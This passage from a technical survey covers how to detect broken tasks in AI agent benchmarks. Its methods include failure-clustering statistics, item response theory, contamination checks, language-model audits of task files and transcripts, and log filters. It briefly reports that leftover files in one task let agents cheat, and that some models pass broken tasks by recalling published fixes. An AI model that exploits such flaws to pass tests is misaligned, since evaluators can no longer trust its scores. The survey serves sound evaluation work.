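Other statistics from the same runs can move the odds further.

| Statistic | If the task is hard | If the task is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Where failed runs stop | At different assertions | Often at one assertion, whatever the approach |
| Partial progress | Stronger agents satisfy more assertions | Strong agents all stall at the same point, or no agent gets anywhere |
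| Order of the agents | Stronger agents pass more often | Passes are unrelated to strength, or weaker agents pass more often |
| Other harnesses and resource limits | Pass rate changes little or gradually | Pass rate jumps if the setup was at fault, and stays low if the instruction or grader was |

Suppose the odds that an unsolved task is broken are 1 to 4, and every failed run on it stops at the same assertion. If that happens on 60% of broken unsolved tasks and 15% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become even. These percentages are invented, but an auditor could estimate real ones by reviewing a few dozen unsolved tasks and counting how often each pattern occurs among the broken and the sound ones.

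Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several clues is correct only if the clues are independent among broken tasks and among sound tasks. Failures at a single assertion and stalled partial progress often come from the same lines of the grader's log, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

### Where the failures fall

A simple measure of clustering is the share of failed runs that stop at the most common failing assertion. If four agents fail five times each and 19 of the 20 runs stop at one assertion, the share is 95%. If the failures are split 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 across five assertions, it is 30%. The auditor should also count how many different agents stopped at the most common assertion, because one agent can make the same mistake in all five of its runs.

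The unfair tests in OpenAI's pylint and sympy examples would leave a clear pattern of this kind. In a Terminal-Bench example from Anthropic, the agent must write a script, but the instructions don't specify where to save it and the tests check only one location. Every run that saves the script elsewhere fails at the same point, even if it works.

A program can follow up such a cluster with little compute by searching the instruction and starting files for the names, file paths and exact strings in the failing assertion. The pylint tests require a function name, `get_annotation`, that appears in neither the instruction nor the starting files, so a reviewer should look at that task early.

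Failures can also cluster on sound tasks. Turkel and colleagues found that the seven tasks that best separated strong models from weak ones each have a requirement that the prompt implies but doesn't state. In one, the player should bounce when shooting the ground nearby, which implies that shooting a wall or the sky should have no effect. Models passed this task in 19% of attempts. Failures on such a task probably cluster at the implied requirement, but stronger models meet it more often, which suggests that a careful reader can infer it. By contrast, Turkel and colleagues dropped a task about food and a hunger bar because its grader checked for behaviour that the prompt didn't make clear.

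### Partial progress

Benchmarks usually report only pass or fail, but the grader's log often shows which assertions passed. In the invented sales task, suppose the tests check 12 months and three of those months contain refunded orders. A weak agent might get 4 months right, a better one 7, and the two strongest 9 each, always missing the three months with refunds. On a hard but sound task, the two strongest agents would more likely get 9 and 11 right and miss different months. A hard final step can also stop every agent at the same point, so a plateau doesn't prove the task is broken, but it is a reason to read the failing assertion.

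Progress can also be measured without the grader. Turkel and colleagues recorded whether each run inspected the objects that the reference solution touches before changing them, and compared runs by the same model on the same task. On 24 tasks that require only scene changes in the game, runs that inspected all of these objects passed 13.4 percentage points more often than runs that inspected none. The difference was 9.8 points on 13 tasks that require only scripting. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 25.7 points for the scene tasks.

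Turkel and colleagues did not use this measure to look for broken tasks, but it could help. If agents regularly inspect everything the solution depends on and still fail, missing information is a less likely cause, which leaves lack of skill or a fault in the task.

### Different harnesses and limits

If an agent keeps failing a task under several harnesses and generous resource limits, a setup fault is unlikely. The task could still be either hard or unfairly tested, because the agent would fail in any harness in both cases. A sudden rise in the pass rate after one change, such as more memory, is more informative because it suggests the cause.

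Existing logs are sometimes enough to rule out a limit as the main cause of failures. In OpenGameEval, 1.4% of attempts, or about 245, hit the five-minute time limit. The six unsolved tasks account for 1,248 failed attempts, so even if every timeout had happened on those tasks, timeouts would explain only about a fifth of their failures. But all the models used the same harness and received text but no images, so a harness that shows them the game might allow an agent to solve some of the six.

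### Item response theory

A task's pass rate doesn't show which agents passed it. Three out of ten agents may solve each of two tasks, but they could be the three strongest agents on one task and the three weakest on the other. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore argues that an estimate of an item's difficulty should account for the capability of the models that fail or solve it.

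The simplest way to check whether stronger agents do better on a task is to subtract pass rates. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses an index equal to the pass rate on an item among the top 27% of models by overall score, minus the pass rate among the bottom 27%. With 13 agents, each group has three. If the top three pass a task 10% of the time and the bottom three 60%, the index is −0.5, and the task is suspect.

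Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses all the agents. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that an agent passes a task as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply the pass rate changes around that point. A program estimates these values for all agents and tasks together by fitting them to the observed passes and failures. Because ability is estimated from the whole benchmark, a shows whether a task ranks agents in the same order as the other tasks do. The table applies the formula to four invented tasks.

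| Task | a | b | Pass rate at θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| Near-zero discrimination | 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Negative discrimination | −1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

Every agent has a low pass rate on the hard task, but stronger agents still pass more often. On the third task, stronger and weaker agents pass at almost the same rate, as might happen if the tests fail at random. On the fourth, stronger agents do worse, as on the METR tasks whose stated target was lower than the required one.

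The difficulty b has little meaning when the discrimination a is close to zero. If every agent passes 10% of the time, the formula puts b about 22 units above the agents' ability when a is 0.1, and about 44 units above when a is 0.05. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these estimates are unstable. It also reports that high-school mathematics has some of the lowest average discrimination of any subject in MMLU. But Vendrow and colleagues traced only 5% of the average model's errors on those questions to faulty questions or answers. Low discrimination can therefore come from sound questions that are hard for most models.

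The model can't show whether a task that no agent has passed is hard or broken. With a = 2 and b = 5, every agent in the table would pass less than 1% of the time. The same is true with a = −2 and b = −5, so the data can't show whether a is positive. Item response theory is useful mainly for tasks with at least one pass, which a zero-pass rule ignores.

Some agent benchmarks use a simpler version that gives every task the same discrimination. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security tasks, this model placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave a range of 48 to 78. Some of those tasks could be broken, but the model can only rate them as difficult. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) cautions that difficulty estimated this way may partly reflect an infeasible task or a strict grader. Its model still predicted the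 observed passes and failures very well, so a good fit is not evidence that the tasks are sound.

### What reviewers found when they read the flagged items

In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) applied the method to the results of 161 systems on 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions, which are about short passages of text. Unlike most users of the method, they allowed discrimination to be negative so that bad questions would show up. They also added a feasibility parameter, which caps the pass rate of even the strongest system.

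They then read 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, including the questions with the most negative discrimination, those with discrimination near zero and the most difficult ones. Questions with negative discrimination were much more likely to be flawed or wrong. The most negative one asks why demand for rentals decreased, and its stored answer is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. A question with low feasibility asks for two types of Turing machine, but the stored answer leaves out five types, and the grader accepts only one continuous span of text from the passage.

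The study shows that the signal works, but it doesn't establish a reliable precision figure for it, because each group had only ten questions and the three people who labelled them agreed only modestly (0.344 out of a possible 1). The study also gives no base rate, because none of the six groups was a random sample.

Land and Bikel's much larger audit extended the formula with a floor c for lucky guesses and a ceiling d for the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model:

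P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

One study fitted each item twice, once assuming that a strong enough model always matches the stored answer (d = 1) and once assuming that the pass rate falls towards zero as models get stronger (d = 0). It flagged an item if d = 0 fitted better, which happened for 874 of 19,164 items. According to the study's reference labels, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong answer or no single best one, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that the method caught a little over half of the defective items.

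Of the 200 items the elaborate model ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong stored answer, excluding items without a single best answer. Ranking items by low discrimination (a) in the two-parameter model gave 95% for the top 100 but only 72.5% for the top 200. Counting how often the ten strongest models rejected the stored answer did nearly as well as the elaborate model, with 91.5% for the top 200.

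These percentages may be too high. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels after reading other models' arguments, so a mistake common to strong models could count as a confirmed defect. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but other models may share its mistakes. The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the team assumed to be correct. Weaker models seemed to guess on those six while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key.

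### How many agents the estimates need

Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with smaller groups of models. The table shows the precision of the 100 most suspicious items.

| Models | Comparing d = 0 with d = 1 | Counting rejections by the ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

On this evidence, the item response model needs results from about 30 models to beat simple counting by a useful margin. Agent benchmarks rarely have that many, and they often include only recent frontier models, whereas even the smaller groups in the table ranged from weak models to very strong ones. The table also covers only the 100 worst of about 19,000 items, and a benchmark of 100 tasks may not have enough extreme cases to reach the same precision.

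With few agents, a sound task can look inverted by chance, meaning that stronger agents appear to pass it less often. If the true correlation between agents' ability and their pass rates on a sound task is 0.5, then by a standard approximation the observed correlation will be negative about 14% of the time with 7 agents. On a benchmark of 84 sound tasks, about 11 would look inverted. With 13 agents the rate falls to about 4%, or three or four tasks, and with 30 it falls to about 0.2%, or usually none. More runs per agent make each pass rate more accurate, but they don't replace additional agents.

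Turkel and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to their 13 agents and describe the result as a diagnostic rather than a precise measurement. About 79% of the variation in ability was between the four model families and the rest was between versions within a family, so the 13 agents provide less information than 13 unrelated ones would. Their model also forces the discrimination parameter a to be positive, so it can find tasks that separate agents well but not inverted tasks, which weaker agents pass more often than stronger ones.

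*Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) allows negative discrimination values in a set of six benchmarks for agents that perceive and act in physical or simulated spaces. Using results from 11 models, it obtained values from −2.60 to 2.62. It flags suspicious items by combining discrimination with the correlation between success on an item and the score on the remaining items. Flagged items go to a review of the answer, the scoring and possible ambiguity. The flag never changes the benchmark's score, which is sensible because with only 11 models some of the negative values are probably noise.

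A sound task can also look inverted because agents differ in their skills, while the formula gives each agent a single ability. In OpenGameEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 13 on tasks that involve writing scripts and eighth on the others. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost equal overall scores, yet their pass rates differed significantly on 17 of the 84 tasks, with one ahead on eight and the other on nine. If most tasks test one skill and a few test another, agents with higher estimated ability may do worse on those few. Comparing agents within each kind of task reduces this problem but leaves fewer tasks for estimating ability.

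### Passes that come from memory

With all these statistics, a pass counts as evidence that a task can be solved from its instruction. But the model may have seen the solution during training, which is called contamination. OpenAI first noticed this in its own models through GPT-5.2's passes on the 31 tasks thought to be almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had information from the release notes.

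OpenAI doesn't say how many of these 31 tasks are among the 82 that its engineers found defective. If all 31 are, one model passed more than a third of the defective tasks, and a zero-pass rule would miss them.

Memory also makes a pass weaker evidence that a task is sound. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken and that a model passes half of the sound ones. If it passes 1% of the broken tasks by luck, 1 of its 451 passes is on a broken task. If it remembers enough to pass 20% of them, 20 of its 470 passes are on broken tasks, or 4%.

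Item response theory can fail to flag such tasks. If the newest models are the strongest and also the only ones that remember the fix, they pass a broken task while older models fail it. The task then has high positive discrimination, like a good task of moderate difficulty.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recalled parts of the issue text and the fix. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

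Contamination's effect on total scores may be shrinking. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks SWE-bench Verified and the similar Multi-SWE-bench for whether a model was trained on a project's code and whether the fix was already in that code before the model's training cutoff. Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the ten best entries' scores on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The loss fell from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries. Some of the loss may come from the remaining tasks being harder, rather than from models remembering the removed ones.

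Even if memory has a small effect on average, it could have a large effect on broken tasks. An agent can solve a sound task by working it out, so memory may add little. On a task with an unstated requirement, remembering the published fix may be the only reliable way to pass.

Turkel and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing 46 tasks whose reference solutions they had kept private with 38 whose solutions were public. If newer models had memorised the public solutions, their scores should have risen more on those tasks. The average difference was 1 percentage point, with an interval from about 7 points in one direction to 5 in the other. That interval is too wide to rule out moderate contamination, and the test can't detect memorisation that older and newer models share.

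Confirmed defects can help identify models that rely on memory. In Land and Bikel's audit, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score answers, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong answers, compared with 38% for similar models. The same check could flag agents that pass many tasks with requirements nobody could infer. Neither pattern proves contamination, since a model may have learned the same habits as the people who wrote the labels, and an agent may guess a function's name correctly.

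## What do model auditors find in task files, and what do transcripts add?

Pass rates and failed assertions can point to a suspect task, but finding the fault still requires reading it. A language model can do the first reading for less than a dollar per task. Static audits use only the task's files, while trajectory audits also use transcripts. Both have found real defects in benchmarks that experts had already checked, along with many complaints that turned out not to matter.

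### How a model audits one task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the BenchGuard paper, describes an audit that needs a single call to a language model. A program puts the task's instruction, environment, grader and reference solution into one prompt, with line numbers on the code. The prompt also includes a list of 14 types of defect and directions to look for faults in the benchmark, not in agents. The model first works out what the task requires, then checks the reference solution, grader, instruction and environment against each other, and finally merges its notes into a list of findings.

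In the BIXBench task on gene activity, for example, the model traces the reference program line by line and finds a command that drops two samples, KL3 and WL3. It finds nothing in the instruction about leaving samples out.

The model then decides whether the omission matters. The prompt distinguishes details that an agent can discover as it works, such as file and column names, from choices that it can't, such as a statistical threshold. An agent that opens the data will see samples called KL3 and WL3 but has no reason to remove them. If it keeps them, it may get different genes and fail, so the omission counts as a possible defect.

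The same omission could appear in the model's notes three times, as a reference solution that discards data, an instruction that leaves out a step, and a grader that rejects a reasonable alternative. The model merges notes that one repair would resolve. Here, a sentence in the instruction naming the excluded samples would resolve all three, so the model reports one finding, which BenchGuard files as an instruction defect, its default for disputed cases. The model also splits a finding in two if someone could fix half of it and leave the other half.

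Each finding cites the lines of code that support it and suggests a repair. It also has a severity, from low (an edge case) to critical (an impossible task), and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard discards findings with a confidence below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these labels are not calibrated, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such findings are right.

All five auditor models rated the dropped samples as a high-severity fault, but Tu and colleagues list it as a strong possible inconsistency, not a confirmed defect. A biologist may have had a good reason to exclude the samples, but an agent following the instruction can't know that reason.

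Mismatches can occur between almost any two parts of a task. The examples below come from Tu and colleagues' audit of ScienceAgentBench and from the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 that Wang and colleagues studied.

| Parts that disagree | Mismatch | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and reference solution | The instruction names one heart-recording file, but the reference program reads another | ScienceAgentBench |
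| Instruction and grader | The instruction asks for molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader looks for drug names | ScienceAgentBench |
| Instruction and environment | The task depends on a YouTube video that may become unavailable | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Reference solution and environment | A protein database changed its output, which broke the reference solution | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
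| Grader and environment | The grader's software can't load models that the same library produced | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |

### Twelve defects that BenchGuard found itself

ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as geoscience and psychology. Its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed it in several rounds, but BenchGuard found 12 more defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. Tu and colleagues counted how many of the 12 each of five models found from the task files alone. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 exactly, the other four identified 7 each, and the five together identified 11.

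These scores are a circular measure of recall because the list contains only defects that BenchGuard had already found. A defect that no model can detect never counts as a miss. If the benchmark had another 12 of those, Opus 4.6 would have found 10 of 24 defects, or 42%, instead of 83%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not an independent measure of recall. The scores do show that models don't reliably find the defects other models found, since four of the five failed to identify 5 of the 12 defects exactly.

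### BIXBench and the cost of combining five models

BIXBench is a better test because people identified its defects. Domain experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The experts worked without BenchGuard's findings, but Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, employs four of the paper's six authors. A language model judged whether each BenchGuard finding described the same root cause as an expert's issue, and the researchers checked every exact match by hand.

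The best single model, Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 of the 24 issues (54.2%), and the five models together matched 20 (83.3%). With two other judge models, the combined count would have been 19 and 17. The five audits cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task. Gemini 3.0 Flash alone cost 53 cents for the 50 tasks. It matched only 11 issues exactly but pointed to at least the right area for 23, which may be enough when a person will read the task anyway.

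The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates. Based on the published percentages, 163 were on the 17 tasks that the experts had revised (9.6 per task) and 220 were on the 33 that they had left unchanged (6.7 per task). Ranking tasks by number of findings would therefore separate the revised tasks from the others only weakly.

Only 111 findings matched a known issue even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 in less than an hour:

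| Type of finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Complaint about the grader with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already receives | 44 |
| Useful clarification that doesn't affect scoring | 44 |
| Strong possible inconsistency | 24 |

After duplicates were removed, the 24 strong findings came from five tasks, including the one with the dropped samples. In another, the instruction is to filter genes by adjusted p-value (a measure of statistical significance), but the reference program filters only by the size of the change in activity. A third task is about the jackdaw, but its stored answer seems to describe the zebra finch. If these are real defects, the experts missed them, and the models' findings were wrongly counted as unmatched in the comparison.

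Tu and colleagues also tried counting an issue only if several models had found it. This would leave fewer findings to read, but at least two models exactly matched only 15 of the 24 issues. At least three models exactly matched 11, fewer than Opus 4.6 found alone.

The experts' list is also narrow, with 21 cases of missing information in an instruction, three errors in reference solutions, and no faults in graders or environments. The 83% recall on this list is therefore weak evidence that a static audit can find a lenient grader or a broken environment. More than half of the models' own findings (209) were also about incomplete instructions, and none were about the environment, partly because BenchGuard assigns disputed cases to the instruction.

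BenchGuard has had less testing on other kinds of benchmark. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild programs from scratch, a version that runs inside a coding agent reported 114 likely faults in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some but had not finished checking the rest. Tu and colleagues leave web tasks, computer-use tasks and repairs to large code repositories for future work.

### Auditing 168 benchmarks

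Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses agents instead of putting all of a task's files into one prompt. One agent downloads a benchmark and writes a program that lists where each task's instruction, tests, reference solution and other files are. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 working in Claude Code, then opens the files and searches them with command-line tools. This works better for large repositories but costs more, about 60 cents per task.

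The auditor imagines giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers in the field. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task has a defect. Severity is 0 for a fair task, 1 for a minor gap that a developer could bridge with some work, and 2 for a major gap that no expertise can bridge. A clear but very difficult task gets 0, and so does a task with a vague instruction that everyone in the field would understand the same way.

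Lenient graders can also count as major defects. One task in Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, asks for the names of three researchers, but the grader checks for only two and accepts anyone with a similar name. So the share of tasks with major issues is larger than the share that agents can't solve.

Wang and colleagues used static audits and found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% for mathematics, 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agentic and tool-use tasks, and over 41% for medical and safety benchmarks. The rate also varied widely among well-known agent benchmarks.

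| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (telecom) | 114 | 0 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4%) | 36 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 5 (6%) | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (12%) | 142 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 (16%) | 75 |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 44 (41%) | 47 |

A model estimated the 25.7%, and people checked only a small sample of its findings. That sample came from 12 frontier benchmarks, none of them medical or about safety. In the 11 with published counts, the auditor found major issues in 442 of 3,151 tasks (14%), so the high overall rate comes mostly from benchmarks outside the sample. Some benchmarks have suspiciously high rates, such as 195 of 200 tasks in ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. One fault in a shared grading script could explain such a rate, but the auditor may also not have received the right files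 or may have misinterpreted how the benchmark works.

The rate for SWE-bench Verified, on the other hand, is probably too low. OpenAI's engineers confirmed defects in 82 of the tasks they reviewed, while the static audit flagged 57 tasks in the whole benchmark, including minor cases. The audit therefore found at most 70% of OpenAI's 82, or 26% counting only major issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, major and minor issues together affect 31% of tasks, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

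### Checking Auto Benchmark Audit against people

Wang and colleagues consider repairs by a benchmark's own maintainers the strongest evidence of a fault, because the maintainers cared enough to fix it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had proposed fixes to 22 tasks without seeing the team's findings. Four tasks needed only more resources or a corrected reference solution, and the fixes to the other 18 addressed 21 issues. A trajectory audit with Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of the 21 issues exactly (66.7% recall), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also use models to review tasks, so these issues may favour faults that models notice.

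The audit missed four issues entirely. One test required the agent to build a program with a tool called `make` and rejected builds made with an equally valid tool. A set of leftover files let agents cheat. One instruction allowed changes to a database, although the grader checked that it was unchanged. The fourth issue was the model-loading fault in the table of mismatches.

On the repaired tasks, 14 of the audit's 24 findings matched a maintainers' fix exactly, a precision of 58.3%. The audit also reported findings on 11 other tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched. Wang and colleagues reviewed the seven of those tasks with major issues and judged 8 of their 11 findings correct. Across both groups, 22 of 35 findings (63%) counted as correct, though some of the 10 unmatched findings on the repaired tasks may be real defects that the maintainers overlooked.

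Wang and colleagues also had people check a sample of findings from other benchmarks:

| Findings checked | Number | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static audit, major | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Static audit, minor | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Trajectory audit, major, SWE-bench Verified only | 25 | 92% | 96% |

One correct static finding came from MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about pictures. One question asks what kind of building a painting was made for, and the answer key gives a royal palace. The auditor recognised the painting as Fra Angelico's Annunciation from the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the right answer is a religious institution. The reviewers disagreed with other findings, such as a complaint that a Toolathlon grader accepted only an unofficial web page as a source.

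The table is weak evidence that transcripts make audits more precise. The static findings came from 12 benchmarks and the trajectory findings from one, which may be easier to audit. The samples are also small, and the 95% intervals for precision overlap, at about 60% to 83% for the major static findings and 75% to 98% for the trajectory findings.

Giving the auditor tools to open files itself helped a little on BIXBench. With Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit exactly matched 15 of the 24 expert issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13, and produced fewer findings on the revised tasks (28 against 31).

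### What transcripts add

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without transcripts. With transcripts, the auditor rated 8.5% more tasks as having a major issue and 2.4% fewer as having only a minor one, so it flagged 6.1% more tasks overall. These figures add up only if they are percentage points, so in a benchmark of 500 tasks, the auditor would rate about 42 more as having a major issue.

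Wang and colleagues define agreement between the two modes as the share of major issues found with transcripts that the static audit also rated as major. Average agreement was 53%, with a range from 29% to 63%. The static audit rated the remaining issues as minor or missed them. Part of the difference is probably chance, because a model that audits the same files twice won't always reach the same rating. Auditing each task twice in the same mode would show how much of the difference comes from the transcripts.

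Some faults appear only when a task runs. Wang and colleagues mention environments that were contaminated during a run or have drifted since release, and failures that produce no error message. Terminal-Bench's protein database task is an example of drift. Its files can all look consistent, but the reference solution fails because an outside service now returns different data. A transcript would show the unexpected output.

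The static audit was better at finding ambiguous metadata and tests that leak information to the agent, which is surprising because the trajectory auditor can read the task files too. It may examine them less closely when it also has a long transcript to read. An auditor that sees a failed run may also attribute the failure to the task too readily, which would make the extra findings less reliable.

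Tu and colleagues also tested whether evidence from agents helps the models find issues. On ScienceAgentBench they added the program an agent had written, and on BIXBench a short summary of what an agent had done. They told the models to treat this evidence as one possible reading of the task and not to assume the agent was right. The table shows how many issues each model matched exactly.

| Auditor model | ScienceAgentBench, files only | With the agent's program | BIXBench, files only | With a summary of the run |
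|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 8 | 11 of 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All five together | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The agent's program helped four of the five models on ScienceAgentBench and hurt none, although the list of defects there is the circular one. On BIXBench, the summaries helped two models, hurt two, and made no difference to the fifth. Opus 4.6 matched five fewer issues with the summaries than without them. Tu and colleagues think the short summaries contained too little information, which is plausible because a complete program shows every choice the agent made. Random variation probably matters too, at least for the two Gemini models, which they ran only once, at a setting that makes the models' answers vary.

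The summaries helped the group pinpoint only one new issue, an instruction that asks for "KEGG enrichment", which can mean either of two statistical methods. The summary described the method an agent had used, which made the ambiguity easier to notice. Similarly, several transcripts in which agents interpret an instruction differently would be stronger evidence of ambiguity than one auditor's opinion. But BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit each look at one task at a time, so they can't detect a fault that shows up only as a pattern across thousands of runs.

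### Benchmarks in which agents use tools

Tasks that involve tools have more parts that can be inconsistent with each other. In a customer-service benchmark, for example, the agent reads a request, calls tools that look up or change records, and has to reach an expected result. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) report that experts who reviewed 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks disagreed with the grader on 92 of them (18.5%).

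*AgentSuite* (Suh, Ji and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents component-based benchmark auditing (COBA) for agents that use tools. COBA looks for mismatches between four components: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with a review by a language model. A fixed rule could detect, for example, that the expected actions use a tool missing from the environment, but a model or a person has to judge whether a customer's request conflicts with an airline's policy. Suh and colleagues say that COBA closely matches expert reviewers and finds problems that are hard to catch by hand.

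A tool can also report that it has done something when it hasn't. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes this fault in MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated health records. When an agent tries to change a record, it receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but the agent isn't told, and the grader treats the message as evidence that the agent did the work. The defect lists of BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit have no category for such a tool, though Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the auditors would miss one.

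They looked for these faults by running the tools. For each tool, a person or a model wrote down what it should do according to its description, and a program then called the tool and compared the records before and after. In τ²-bench, the description of a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line requires the line to be active. The program called it on a suspended line, and the tool added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80, because someone had disabled the check in the code. An agent that follows the benchmark's reference solutions would never trigger this fault.

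Running the tools found little that reading the code could not. A simple scan of the code, without running anything, flagged 14 of 17 places with confirmed faults, although Bellibatlu and colleagues had designed some of the scan's checks after seeing the faults. When they tested 12 new tools from AgentDojo, another tool-use benchmark, running the tools revealed one fault the scan had missed. Running the tools also missed most of the faults they planted to test the method. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the written promises covered the fault, but none of the program's test calls triggered it.

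## How are thousands of transcripts searched for environment faults?

Some environment faults show up only as a pattern across many runs, such as a search site that starts blocking agents partway through an evaluation, and the runs produce too much text for people to read in full. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a benchmark of 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens of output. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Auditors therefore start with text filters that need little compute, ask a language model a written question about every transcript, group the answers, and check a sample by hand.

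### Filters for known error messages

Missing software, blocked connections and full disks usually leave a standard message in the output of the agent's tools. A program can search thousands of transcripts for these messages with very little computation, but the same messages also appear in runs without environment faults.

| Possible fault | Typical text in a tool's output | Harmless cause of the same text |
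|---|---|---|
| Missing program | "command not found" | The agent checks whether a program exists, then uses another |
| Missing package | "No module named" | The agent installs the package and carries on |
| Blocked connection | "Connection refused" | The agent hasn't started its own server yet |
| Time limit too short | "timed out" | The agent's program contains an endless loop |
| Disk too small | "No space left on device" | The agent's program writes far too much data |

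*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for missing programs that reads only tool outputs, so it ignores an agent that merely writes about a missing program. For each failed command, it returns the name and the place in the transcript. An auditor can then count the failures by task. If the same program is reported missing in all ten runs of a task, the environment probably lacks something that agents commonly try to use. If it is reported missing in only one run, the agent may have tried to use an unusual tool.

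Auditors need these counts because errors are common. On SciCode, where agents program scientific algorithms, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found tool errors in 98% of failed runs and in every successful run (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). A filter for any error would have flagged nearly every transcript.

Filters can also use the data stored with each run, such as its length and the reason it ended. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which summarises some of Transluce's research, gives an example from Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex in the same harness, and 49% of its runs timed out, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The summary attributes the gap to time-outs rather than ability. That is plausible, but a model may also run out of time because it doesn't know how to solve the task. Rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer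 limit would show how many the model could solve.

Searching for fixed phrases works badly when the wording varies. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with the phrases "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found only a few of them because models refuse in many ways. Error messages from software are more uniform, but some faults have no standard message, such as a website stopping an agent with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) or returning a page without the expected content.

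### One question for every transcript

A language model can recognise faults that have no fixed wording. The simplest approach is to ask it whether a transcript shows a misconfigured environment, as a sample program in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* does. A more precise question leads to fewer disagreements later about what counts as a fault. For example, the question might be whether something the task requires, such as a program, file or website, was unavailable for a reason the agent couldn't fix. The prompt should also list what doesn't count, such as an error that the agent caused or got around.

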